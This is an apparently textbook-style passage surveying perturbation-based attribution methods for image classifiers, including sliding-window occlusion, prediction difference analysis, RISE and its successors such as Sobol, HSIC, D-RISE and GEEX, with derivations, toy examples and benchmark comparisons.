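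Gu and Tresp (2019) describe the same failure, which they call saturation, in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*. Their toy classifier outputs the largest of three inputs, and all three get zero importance when their values are (1, 1, 0).

They also tested five ImageNet classifiers on a photograph of two zebras, removing a zebra's head in one version and part of the body in two others. Every classifier assigned the intact photograph a zebra probability of at least 0.98, and no removal changed this by as much as 0.01. For AlexNet and Inception, the probability stayed the same to four decimal places. Filling the gaps with noise led to the same conclusion. Using logits instead of probabilities did not always help, so the flatness of softmax near 1 was only part of the problem. The photograph favours their argument, because a second zebra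 makes redundancy especially likely.

Saturation can also make the background look important. For a photograph of a tiger, an occlusion-type method marked the grass as relevant. Gu and Tresp suggest that this happened because hiding part of the tiger hardly changed the score, so a small drop from hiding some background stood out. Heat maps often make this worse because software usually scales the colours to the largest value in the map, so a maximum drop of 0.001 looks the same as one of 0.8. Printing the largest drop next to the map avoids this misunderstanding.

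Hiding two windows at once would reveal redundant pairs, but 441 positions form 97,020 pairs. Removing parts cumulatively takes less computation. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) divided photographs of scenes into segments and repeatedly removed whichever segment lowered the score least, until the network gave a wrong answer. In the four-cell picture, this would remove C and D, then either A or B, and then show that the remaining cell is indispensable. With segments that people had drawn around objects, the bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms, walls in 28% and windows in 21%. The remaining segments form an approximate preservation mask, which doesn't show whether a different set would also have been enough.

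Gu and Tresp instead show the network one patch at a time, enlarged to fill the input, and rank the patches by the score each gets on its own. In their toy example, this correctly gives the first two inputs equal importance and the third none. The method fails when the classifier needs both of the first two inputs, because no input raises the score on its own and all three get the same value, including the irrelevant one. Enlarging patches also works best with classifiers that are robust to changes in scale and position.

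Redundancy also matters when researchers use occlusion as a standard for judging other methods. Selvaraju and colleagues proposed Grad-CAM, which derives a coarse map from gradients at the last convolutional layer. They argued that it was faithful to the network because its maps agreed with occlusion maps better than those of several rival methods did. The average rank correlations over 2,510 images were all weak, at 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 to 0.220 for the others. Disagreement with an occlusion map is not necessarily an error, since a method that correctly marked both sheep in the four-cell picture would disagree with a one-cell occlusion map.

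### Random pixels and prediction difference analysis

Convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, including those of a grey square, so Zhou and colleagues filled their windows with random pixels. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that this reduces the risk of accidentally adding a feature to the picture. In their experiments, the colour of a plain square affected which features appeared important.

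Zhou and colleagues used the random patches to estimate how large an area of the picture affects each unit in a network. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most and made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with an 11 × 11 patch in a different place, using a stride of 3. They recorded how much the unit's activity changed, centred the maps on the unit's location and averaged them. In the last pooling layer of their scene classifier, a unit's connections cover a square 195 pixels wide, but the area that had a noticeable effect was only about 72 pixels wide on average. Small patches might underestimate this area if the evidence near its edge is weak or redundant.

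*Prediction difference analysis* avoids choosing a single filler. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko introduced it in 2008, and Zintgraf and colleagues adapted it to image classifiers. The aim is to find what the network would predict if the content of the window were unknown. Retraining the classifier without each region would be impractical, so the method averages the prediction over possible contents v, weighted by how probable they are given the rest of the picture:

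p(c | window unknown) = Σ p(v | rest of picture) · p(c | picture with v in the window)

Zintgraf and colleagues chose v based on the surrounding pixels, which the 2008 version had not considered, reasoning that a pixel depends mostly on its neighbours. They placed a larger patch around each window and drew the window's content from a multivariate normal distribution, conditional on the surrounding pixels in that patch. The window was usually 10 pixels wide and the patch 14. They drew ten samples per window, since more made no significant difference, and moved the window one pixel at a time. Each pixel's attribution score is the average over the windows that contained it.

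They measured the change as a *weight of evidence*, the difference in the logarithm of the odds:

weight of evidence = log₂ odds(c | picture) − log₂ odds(c | window unknown), where odds = p/(1 − p)

A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 lowers the odds from 99 to 9, a change of 3.5 bits in log-odds. A fall of the same size from 0.59 to 0.50 is only 0.5 bits. Some of the zebra results look different on this scale. When Gu and Tresp removed the head, one classifier's probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.9995, which is roughly a fivefold drop in the odds. Log-odds magnify such small changes, but they don't reveal fully redundant evidence, because removing one piece of it leaves the probability unchanged.

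With conditional sampling, a region gets a high value only if it matters for the category and is hard to predict from its neighbours. In a photograph of a saxophone, the older version gave too much importance to easily predictable pixels, while conditional sampling concentrated the map more on the object. But if a network relies on a region that is easy to predict, such as the middle of a large patch of uniform texture, the samples restore much of what the window removed, and the map understates that reliance.

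With an input width of 224 pixels, drawing ten samples at each of 46,225 window positions requires 462,250 model calls. Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network. Later methods fill the window with content from a generative model. A later section discusses these and other ways to make masked images more natural.

### When hiding a region raises the score

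Some regions get negative values because the score rises when they are hidden. Zintgraf and colleagues interpret such a region as evidence against the category. In a photograph that a network correctly classified as a cockatoo, the bird's face counted as evidence for "cockatoo" and parts of its body counted against it. The researchers thought the body had most likely counted as evidence for the network's second choice, "white wolf".

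Whether a region counts against a category can depend on the choice of score. Suppose cell C in the four-cell picture contains a dog, and a classifier with only two categories, "sheep" and "dog", gives each a logit of 3. The probability of "sheep" is then 0.5. Hiding C lowers the dog logit to 0 and leaves the sheep logit at 3, so the probability of "sheep" rises to 0.95. A map of the probability therefore gives C a value of −0.45, while a map of the sheep logit gives it zero. Both are correct, because the dog raises the dog logit, which lowers the probability of "sheep" through the softmax without changing the sheep logit.

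Zintgraf and colleagues saw this difference in a photograph of an elephant. The network's three highest-scoring categories were all kinds of elephant. Their maps looked similar before softmax but differed after it, showing that the network used the ears to tell the three apart. Comparing categories this way requires no extra model calls, because every run of the network returns a score for each category.

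Other negative values have no obvious explanation. In Gu and Tresp's zebra experiment, removing part of a zebra's body raised one classifier's probability of "zebra" from 0.9805 to 0.9900, which, taken literally, would make that part evidence against "zebra". The part may have resembled something in another category, or the replacement may have introduced a pattern that the network associates with zebras. One can check by repeating the measurement with another filler and seeing which categories lose probability. The EEG study combined the absolute values of its results, which avoids negative numbers but gives evidence for and against depression the same sign.

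### Windows that follow the content

In a video, a square that stays in one place covers different objects as they move past. In *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022) move the occluded region with the content. They place a grid of points on the first frame and move each point from frame to frame according to the *optical flow*, an estimate of how the content at each pixel moves. A rectangle around each point hides the same content until the point leaves the picture. A large object may need several rectangles, so the method combines each one with others whose points move in similar directions.

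To save model calls, Uchiyama and colleagues also offer an approximation. They compute the gradient once and use the straight-line formula from the first section to estimate the score for every mask. This makes the method fast, but it is no longer a black-box method, and the formula can be badly wrong for large changes. Ancona and colleagues provide a formula that shows what the approximation leaves out. For a single feature with value xᵢ,

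drop on setting xᵢ to zero = xᵢ × (average gradient as the feature goes from 0 to xᵢ)

The approximation replaces the average gradient with the gradient at the original value.

With simulated images, researchers can hide a known object exactly instead of searching for it with a window. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues, 2021) studied two networks that look for galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy. The test images included 5,000 simulated lenses, and the researchers measured performance over whole test sets instead of mapping each image. Both networks were highly sensitive to hiding the distant galaxy's light, which is the right evidence to use. They were also highly sensitive to the simulated blur of the telescope. The researchers identified this as a weakness in the training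 data, and no map of important regions would have shown it.

### Mutation scans in genomics

Geneticists use a version of sliding-window occlusion on networks that take a DNA sequence as input and predict, for example, whether a particular protein will bind to it. The window is a single letter. A program replaces each letter with the three alternatives in turn and records each change in the prediction. A sequence of 1,000 letters requires 3,000 model calls, plus one for the original. The result is a table with a value for every possible single-letter substitution.

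The method, often called *in silico mutagenesis*, needs no artificial filler because every altered input is still a possible DNA sequence. Its values are predictions about mutations that a laboratory could make and test. The changes from a position's three substitutions can be summarized as one importance value, such as their average or the largest of them, but the choice of summary can affect how positions rank.

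Redundancy causes the same problem in sequences as in photographs. If a sequence contains two copies of a binding site and the network needs only one, no single mutation changes the prediction much, and both sites look unimportant. Testing every pair of mutations in a sequence of 1,000 letters would find both sites, but would take about 4.5 million model calls. Replacing a whole suspected site takes far fewer calls, and if the sequence contains a second copy, the experimenter can replace both together.

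## Random masks: the RISE method

A sliding window misses evidence when other parts of the picture support the same prediction, and testing every pair of windows takes too many model calls. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) instead tests a random sample of the possible combinations. Each mask hides about half of the picture in scattered blocks, and the network scores several thousand of the masked pictures. A pixel gets a high value if the average score was high when that pixel was visible.

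### From a conditional average to a sum of masks

Let M be a random mask that is either 1 or 0 at each pixel, and let f be the network's score. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of pixel i in a picture x as the expected score given that the pixel is visible:

S(i) = E[f(x·M) | M(i) = 1]

Multiplying by the mask sets the hidden pixels to zero. Because preprocessing has already subtracted the average colour of the training photographs, zero represents that average colour rather than black, as Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) explain in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*.

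The expectation is a sum over all possible masks m, in which each score counts in proportion to the probability of m given that pixel i is visible. By the definition of conditional probability, this is P(M = m and M(i) = 1) divided by P(M(i) = 1). The numerator is P(M = m) if the mask m shows the pixel and zero if it doesn't, which is the same as m(i)·P(M = m). Therefore

S(i) = (1 / P(M(i) = 1)) · Σ f(x·m) · m(i) · P(M = m)

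The same sum applies to every pixel, so the whole map is a weighted sum of masks. Each mask's weight is the score of the masked picture multiplied by the probability of drawing that mask.

Nobody can run the network on every mask, so RISE draws N masks at random and uses their average. If each pixel is visible with probability p, the estimate is

S(i) ≈ (1 / (N·p)) · Σ f(x·Mₙ) · Mₙ(i)

The calculation needs no gradients, and because no model call depends on the result of another, they can all run in parallel.

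Bubbles estimates the same kind of conditional average from human answers, counting a correct answer as 1 and a mistake as 0. The formulas differ slightly in that Bubbles divides by the sum of the masks used in the experiment, while RISE divides by N·p, the expected value of that sum.

### How RISE makes its masks

Switching each pixel on or off independently would be the simplest way to make a random mask. Petsiuk and colleagues rejected it for two reasons. Slight changes in pixel values can cause large changes in a network's score, so a fine speckle might have an effect that has nothing to do with hiding evidence. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels also has 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ such masks, and a larger space of masks requires more samples for a good estimate. They used this procedure instead:

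1. Fill a 7 × 7 grid with ones and zeros. Each cell gets a 1 with probability p, independently of the others.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, so that the values change gradually from one cell to the next.
3. Cut out a square of 224 × 224 pixels at a random position.

The coarse grid reduces the number of patterns to 2⁴⁹ and hides areas large enough to affect the model's output. Interpolation avoids sharp edges in the masked picture and makes the final map smooth. The random cut shifts the cells by a different amount each time. Without it, the same pixels would always share a cell, and only the interpolation could give them different values in the map.

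After the enlargement, many mask values lie between 0 and 1, so a pixel can be partly visible. RISE keeps the same formula, which now weights each score by how visible the pixel was. Covert and colleagues make clear that the formula gives the exact conditional average only if one ignores the enlargement.

The grid size controls how much detail a map can show. When seven cells are stretched over 256 pixels, each is about 37 pixels wide. The paper's figure is 32, which is 224 divided by 7. If the score is a sum of contributions from each pixel, the RISE map is a constant plus those contributions blurred over a distance of up to two cells. Murray and Gold derived a formula of the same form for Bubbles.

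A finer grid produces a less blurred map but needs more masks. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022), a master's thesis on RISE, reports that maps from grids with fewer than about six cells per side converged quickly but were imprecise. Maps from grids with more than 12 cells per side were noisy unless over 10,000 masks were used. When cells are small and few are left visible, any one mask is also less likely to show a whole feature.

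Another problem with coarse grids is that, at extreme values of p, a mask is more likely to hide everything or nothing, which gives no information about where the evidence is. This almost never happens for a 7 × 7 grid with p = ½, but for a 4 × 4 grid with p = ⅛, about 12% of the masks hide the whole picture.

### Redundant evidence in the four-cell picture

With p = ½, RISE gives the four-cell picture the same values as Bubbles, 0.9 for A and B and 0.7 for C and D. A one-cell sliding window gave all four cells zero. RISE does better because half of its masks hide B, and in those masks the score is 0.9 if A is visible and 0.1 if A is hidden. This works however far apart the two sheep are. If they were in A and D, no window narrower than the picture could cover both and lower the score, but RISE would still give both cells 0.9.

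The probability of visibility, p, controls how strongly redundant evidence stands out. In the four-cell picture, the difference between a sheep cell and an empty one is 0.8 × (1 − p)². This is 0.2 at p = ½ and about 0.65 at p = 0.1, but only 0.008 at p = 0.9, where a mask rarely hides both sheep. Low visibility doesn't help if the classifier needs to see both A and B, because few masks then show the two together. The difference is then 0.8 × p × (1 − p), which peaks at 0.2 for p = ½ and falls to about 0.07 at p = 0.1 or 0.9. One half is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which kind of evidence a picture contains.

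### Why irrelevant regions do not get zero

A pixel that makes no difference gets the overall average, as in a Bubbles map. This average is 0.7 for C and D. In *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001) held people's accuracy at 75%, so an uninformative region in their Bubbles maps would have had a value of about 0.75.

A value of 0.7 in a RISE map can't be interpreted by itself, because it marks an irrelevant pixel in one map and could mark the most important pixel in another. In two RISE maps from *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020), the values ran from 0.016 to 0.023 and from 0.375 to 0.550. Every pixel in the second map has a higher value than every pixel in the first, but this reflects only how high the model's score stayed under masking, so only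 differences within a map are informative about the pixels.

The three imaginary classifiers from the first section show what these differences leave out:

| RISE value at p = ½ | A or B is enough | A and B each add 0.4 | Both A and B needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C and D | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

RISE correctly puts A and B above C and D in all three cases, but the difference is always 0.2. Only the background distinguishes the classifiers, because masking lowers the score more often when the classifier needs both sheep. Even this distinction is lost in a heat map whose colours are scaled to its own values. The background is also hard to interpret for a real photograph, because it depends on everything that affects how the network responds to masked pictures, including the filler.

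Hatakeyama and colleagues remove the background by subtracting the average score when the pixel is hidden from the average when it is visible. In the four-cell picture this gives A and B 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and C and D 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. An irrelevant pixel now gets zero, apart from sampling error, and a pixel whose presence lowers the score gets a negative value. The correction needs no extra model calls. The program only has to replace the factor Mₙ(i)/p in the estimate with

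(Mₙ(i) − p) / (p·(1 − p))

This is the same as subtracting the average score from the whole RISE map and dividing by 1 − p. The pixels stay in the same order, so the deletion score, insertion score and pointing game result don't change. But readers can see more easily which regions are irrelevant. The saliency-map toolkit XAITK offers RISE with a "debiased" option that is on by default.

### The original tests

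Petsiuk and colleagues set p to ½ and used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. They chose the number of masks by experiment, but the paper does not justify the settings, as Brunke and colleagues complain. Many users have adopted them anyway. Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise* defaults to 8,000 masks, a 7 × 7 grid and p = 0.5. DIANNA's *Source code for rise_image* instead defaults to 1,000 masks, an 8 × 8 grid and an automatically tuned value of p.

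The first comparison used explanations of the network's most probable category for ImageNet photographs. One of the other methods was LIME, which also hides random combinations of regions. Its regions are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and it fits a linear model to the resulting scores.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
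| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE had the best score in every column (lower is better for deletion, higher for insertion). Its narrowest lead was 0.003, over LIME on VGG16 deletion, which is about equal to the standard deviation between three runs of RISE.

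RISE used 8,000 samples for ResNet50, while LIME used 1,000 and the sliding window, 64 pixels wide with a stride of 8, took 441 model calls. The table shows that RISE produced better maps by these measures, but not that it would do so if every method had the same number of calls. Grad-CAM needs far less computation than any of the others, but it requires access to the inside of the network.

In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) later ran RISE with its default settings on groups of 500 ImageNet photographs. Their deletion scores, 0.116 for ResNet50 and 0.113 for VGG16, were slightly worse than the original ones. They also dispute that the deletion score is a fair test, because it relies on the network's response to heavily damaged pictures.

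For the pointing game, Petsiuk and colleagues used PASCAL VOC and MSCOCO, two collections of photographs in which people have marked the objects. All the rival methods in this test used the network's internals. The table gives the percentage of hits for RISE and for the best rival:

| Network and photographs | RISE | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, VOC | 87.3 | 80.0 (c-MWP) |
| VGG16, MSCOCO | 50.7 | 49.6 (c-MWP) |
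| ResNet50, VOC | 88.9 | 90.6 (CAM) |
| ResNet50, MSCOCO | 55.6 | 58.4 (CAM) |

CAM reads a map from the activity in a network's last convolutional layer and works only with certain architectures, so VGG16 has no CAM result. The other method, c-MWP, traces the evidence for a category backwards through the layers. RISE scored slightly lower than both on ResNet50, which is still a good result for a method without access to the network's internals. But this test favours RISE in one respect, because a noisy background does no harm unless it contains the map's highest peak.

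### Sheep, cows and captions

One set of masks can explain all of a network's predictions for a picture. Petsiuk and colleagues could therefore compare the maps for "cow" and "sheep" for the photograph of sheep. The black sheep stood out in the "cow" map. From the comparison, they concluded that the network recognised only the white sheep as sheep.

This is unlikely to be due to the softmax effect from the previous section, in which evidence for one category lowers the probability of another. The same network's scores for "bird" and "person" in the photograph of two birds add up to more than 100%, which softmax probabilities cannot do.

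RISE works with any score that depends on a picture, and Petsiuk and colleagues also tried it on a captioning network, which describes a picture one word at a time. The score was the probability of the next word, given the picture and the words so far:

f = P(next word | picture, previous words)

For a street scene that the network had captioned "A horse and carriage on a city street," RISE produced one map for "horse", given "A", and another for "carriage", given "A horse and". The sentence need not come from the network, so RISE could also map the word "white", which was not in the caption. The RISE paper demonstrated this on a single picture and did not measure how accurate such maps are.

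### Noisy maps and sampling error

In some of the failures shown in the RISE paper's appendix, the map marks the right features but also has strong values scattered over the background. Petsiuk and colleagues attributed this partly to sampling error, and noticed it especially when a picture contained objects of different sizes. A single grid is unlikely to suit all of these objects, because a cell that covers a small object also covers its surroundings, while a large object extends over many cells, any of which may be unnecessary.

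To see how large the sampling error is, suppose the network gives the same score c to every masked picture. The true map then has the value c everywhere, but the estimate for a pixel is c times the share of masks that showed it, divided by p. With on-off masks and p = ½, the estimate's standard deviation is c/√N, or about 1.1% of the score for 8,000 masks. Halving the error takes four times as many masks. Because the masks consist of large soft blocks, neighbouring pixels share most of their error, so the noise appears as blobs that could be mistaken for parts of an object.

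An error of 1% is harmless when the important pixels differ from the rest by 0.2, so RISE handles a little redundancy well. It handles a lot of redundancy badly. If the photograph contained five sheep and any one were enough, the difference at p = ½ would be only 0.8 × (½)⁵ = 0.025, and the noise would be clearly visible.

Qiu and colleagues found an extreme form of this problem, in which RISE produced almost the same map for some photographs whatever they showed, close to the average of all the masks. They counted a map as degraded if its correlation with the average mask was above 0.8, which happened in about 7.4% of cases. Typically the object nearly filled the picture, so no mask changed the score much. Dividing by the sum of the masks actually drawn, as Bubbles does, would remove this pattern, since a constant score would then give a flat map.

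Brunke and colleagues tested how repeatable RISE maps are by running RISE three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a new set of 32,768 masks each time, four times the original number. The three maps agreed closely enough to meet their threshold for only 389 photographs. The researchers chose the threshold themselves and checked it by eye, and any photograph would eventually meet it with enough masks. For a photograph of goldfish, the maps disagreed at p = 0.5 but met the threshold at p = 0.1. One would expect this if the evidence in the photograph was highly redundant, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

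Using far fewer masks can make a map almost worthless. *GeoXplain* (2026) applies RISE to neural networks that forecast the weather. In a test of only nine cases, the correlation between maps from independent sets of masks averaged about 0.06 with 32 masks and about 0.68 with 1,024.

Petsiuk and colleagues reported very small differences between their three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0005 for the ResNet50 deletion score. They took similarly small variation in the pointing game as evidence that RISE is robust to the choice of random masks. However, these scores are averages over thousands of photographs, so the errors of individual maps largely cancel out. The small variation shows that the benchmark results are repeatable, but checking the map for a single photograph requires running RISE again with new masks and seeing which parts remain.

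## Later random-mask methods

RISE needs thousands of model calls per map, and the map often still shows visible sampling noise. For classifiers of microscope slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* lists the number of calls among the main practical constraints on RISE-style methods. Most successors keep the random masks and change one part of the procedure, such as the statistic they compute from the scores, the output they explain, or the way they alter the image. A few use earlier scores to choose which regions to test next.

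### Shares of the variance

When a program masks a picture at random, the score varies from one masked copy to the next. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, measure how much of this variance each region accounts for. If Mᵢ is the mask's value at region i and f is the score, the *first-order Sobol index* is

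Sᵢ = Var(E[f | Mᵢ]) / Var(f)

This is the share of the variance that region i explains by itself. The *total Sobol index* also includes the region's interactions with all the others:

Tᵢ = E[Var(f | every mask value except Mᵢ)] / Var(f)

The numerator is the average variance that remains when all the other regions stay fixed and region i changes. A large gap between T and S means that the region's effect depends heavily on what else is visible.

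In the four-cell picture, with on-off masks that show each cell half the time, C and D get zero on both indices. A and B get these values:

| Value for A (B gets the same) | A or B is enough | A and B each add 0.4 | Both A and B needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Total index | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

RISE scored A and B 0.2 higher than the other cells in all three cases. The Sobol indices distinguish the classifier that adds up its evidence from the other two. They can't be used to distinguish "either is enough" from "both needed", because variance measures the size of an effect, not its direction.

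Fel and colleagues use an 11 × 11 grid whose mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They draw two sets of N = 32 masks. For each of the d = 121 cells, they then copy the first set and replace only that cell's values with those from the second. If fⱼ is the score for mask j of the first set, fⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the score after the replacement in cell i, and V is the variance of the scores, the estimate is

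Tᵢ ≈ Σ (fⱼ − fⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)² / (2N·V)

The total is N(d + 2) = 32 × 123 = 3,936 model calls, about half of the 8,000 that RISE used for ResNet50. The masks come from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the possible values more evenly than independent draws. Comparing pairs also avoids a source of noise that affects RISE. If a cell is irrelevant, the two scores in each pair are equal and the cell's estimate is exactly zero, even with few masks.

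Fel and colleagues measured how quickly total Sobol index and RISE maps settle by comparing each map with the same method's map after 10,000 calls, using 7 × 7 grids for both. The average rank correlation was 0.8 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE after 1,000 calls, and 0.97 and 0.73 after 7,000. This shows that Sobol maps are more repeatable, but not that they are more accurate. On ImageNet photographs, Sobol had slightly better deletion scores than RISE for all four networks, for example 0.121 against 0.127 for ResNet50V2. With only 492 calls, the Sobol score worsened to 0.151, which was still better than the 0.235 from removing pixels in random order.

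A variance cannot be negative, so a region that lowers the score looks as important as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a signed version, which multiplies Tᵢ by the sign of the drop in score when region i alone is hidden. In the pointing game on VOC photographs, the signed version raised the hit rate for VGG16 from 87.7% to 89.8% but lowered it for ResNet50 from 89.6% to 86.7%. It also has the same weakness as one-at-a-time occlusion. If either region A or region B is enough to maintain the score, hiding only one of them changes nothing, so both get a sign of zero and disappear from the map.

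The Sobol method did less well on text. When Fel and colleagues explained how the language model BERT classified film reviews, removing one word at a time ranked the words better than either Sobol version. The Sobol masks removed half the words on average, which often left no evidence. With masks that removed far fewer words, the method did about as well as single-word removal.

### Dependence between mask and score

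Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, treat a region as important if the score depends statistically on whether the region is visible. Their measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), compares pairs of masked pictures. A function k says how similar two masks m and m′ are at region i, and a function l says how similar the two scores y and y′ are:

HSIC = E[k(m,m′)·l(y,y′)] + E[k(m,m′)]·E[l(y,y′)] − 2E[E′[k(m,m′)]·E′[l(y,y′)]]

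E′ averages over the second picture only. Novello and colleagues use on-off masks with visibility ½ and, apart from a constant that cancels out, set k to ½ if the two masks treat the region alike and −½ if they don't. The formula then shrinks to

HSIC = ¼ × (average l when the masks agree on the region − average l when they disagree)

The value of l is 1 when two scores are equal and falls towards zero as they move apart. In the four-cell picture, where either sheep is enough, two random masks give the same score 75% of the time if they agree on A and 50% of the time if they disagree. They give the same score 62.5% of the time whether or not they agree on C, so C gets an attribution of zero.

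A single batch of masks serves all the regions, so the method needs no separate copies for each cell. Novello and colleagues used a 7 × 7 grid and either 764 or 1,536 masks, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, another way of covering the possibilities evenly. Even the larger number is less than a fifth of the usual 8,000 for RISE. They compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with these results for ResNet50:

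| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.4 |
| Sobol, total index | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.3 |
| HSIC, 764 calls | 0.106 | 0.470 | 1.0 |
| HSIC, 1,536 calls | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.7 |

HSIC had the best deletion scores, but RISE was clearly ahead on insertion. Novello and colleagues suggest that RISE's more spread-out maps score well on insertion because they restore secondary evidence early, while sharp maps do better on deletion. Sobol had the lowest insertion score of the three. Fel and colleagues had reported insertion only in their supplement, arguing that the first few restored pixels influence the score too much.

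A later comparison was less favourable to HSIC. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared HSIC with RISE on photographs that the networks classified correctly. For ResNet-101, HSIC was better on deletion (0.227 against 0.248) and about equal on insertion. For a version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, RISE was slightly better on both measures. The evidence that HSIC needs fewer model calls is therefore stronger than the evidence that it generally produces better maps.

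HSIC can also reveal pairs of regions that matter together. The interaction is what remains after subtracting each region's own value from the value for the pair:

interaction of i and j = HSIC for i and j together − HSIC for i − HSIC for j

A 7 × 7 grid has 1,176 pairs of regions, and the existing scores are enough to calculate the interaction for every pair. For a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers was 9.2, while the most important single region, around the eye and forehead, had a value of 8.2. Novello and colleagues chose the examples for illustration and say that not all pictures have significant interactions. A positive interaction doesn't prove that the effects of two regions are non-additive. If A and B each add exactly 0.4 to the score, the HSIC interaction is still above zero, because when the difference between two scores doubles, the drop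 in l is less than four times as large.

### Explaining one detected object

When RISE is applied to a classifier, it can use the score for the same class after every mask. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position and class probabilities, and masking can move, relabel or remove any of them. Applying RISE to one box therefore requires a way to identify that box in the output for each masked image.

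Petsiuk, Saenko and five colleagues solved this in 2021 with D-RISE, which keeps the random masks of RISE but uses a similarity score as the output. As Novello and colleagues describe it, the score combines three quantities:

- box overlap, or *intersection over union*, which is the area that the old and new boxes share divided by the area that they cover together
- the cosine similarity between the two lists of class probabilities, which is 1 if the lists are proportional to each other
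- *objectness*, the detector's estimate of the probability that the new box contains any object at all

The product of the overlap, class similarity and objectness is high only if all three are high. For example, an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.95 give a score of about 0.68. The score uses only the detector's output, so it depends less on the detector's design. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in *Explaining What Machines See*, distinguish two-stage detectors, which first propose regions and then classify them, from single-stage detectors, which predict boxes and classes together. Some explanation methods work with only one type.

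HSIC can use the same kind of score. On 1,000 photographs from COCO, Novello and colleagues explained the boxes predicted by the detector YOLOv4, using D-RISE with 5,000 masks and the version of HSIC that needs less computation. HSIC took 34 seconds per picture, compared with 155 for D-RISE. Its insertion score was better (0.658 against 0.634) and its deletion score was worse (0.088 against 0.074). In one photograph, the detector had labelled a zebra as a cat. The HSIC map highlighted a real cat in the corner, but D-RISE did not, even with many masks and several grid sizes.

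A combined score does not show which part of the detection changed. A region that keeps the box in the right place can have the same value as one that identifies the animal. A separate map for each component of the score, made from the same masked images, can distinguish the two.

### Dropping tokens and adding noise

RISE has to fill the hidden blocks with something. Transformer Input Sampling avoids this for vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and process each patch as a separate unit, called a *token*. The method drops some of the tokens and runs the network on the rest. A later section explains why this is different from hiding pixels. The method works only with transformers, and the user must be able to remove tokens inside the network, which an online service that accepts only pictures doesn't allow.

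RISE's coarse grid also makes its maps blurry. Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, aim for much finer detail with a method called GEEX, which adds random noise instead of hiding blocks. If ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average of the noise patterns, each weighted by the score it produced, estimates the gradient:

gradient at x ≈ (1/n) · Σ f(x + ε)·ε / σ²

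This is reverse correlation with a network's score in place of a person's answer. The estimate has the same weakness as a real gradient, since it is close to zero wherever the score is flat. GEEX therefore starts from a baseline picture b, such as a blurred copy, and samples noisy pictures at random points along the straight path from b to x:

importance = (x − b) · (1/n) · Σ f(b + α(x − b) + ε)·ε / σ², with α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

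Given enough samples, the importance values add up to f(x) − f(b). GEEX is a black-box version of *integrated gradients*, which averages real gradients along the same path. In the four-cell picture, GEEX gives A and B 0.4 each if a half-visible cell affects the score like a cell that is visible half the time. These are the Shapley values, so they have the same ambiguity.

Cai and Wunder tested GEEX on Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier, with 5,000 model calls per map for each black-box method. They removed pixels in order of importance and calculated the average relative fall in the score, so higher values are better:

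| Ranking method | Pixels replaced by the blurred baseline | Pixels replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.881 | 0.916 |
| GEEX | 0.795 | 0.906 |
| RISE | 0.766 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.693 | 0.884 |
| Estimated gradient without the path | 0.381 | 0.729 |
| Random order | 0.400 | 0.743 |

GEEX beat the other black-box methods. Integrating along a path was essential, since the estimated gradient alone did worse than a random order. The comparison with integrated gradients depends on what replaces the removed pixels. With noise, all the scores are high and close together, because noise destroys the picture quickly whatever order the pixels are removed in.

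GEEX still has to estimate the importance of all 268,203 values in a 299 × 299 pixel colour picture from 5,000 scores. To reduce the noise in the maps, Cai and Wunder blur the noise patterns slightly so that neighbouring pixels change together. They acknowledge that this breaks the gradient estimate's assumption that pixels are independent. With more model calls, GEEX came closer to integrated gradients, and it did slightly better on small pictures of handwritten digits (0.947 against 0.943).

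### Letting earlier answers guide the search

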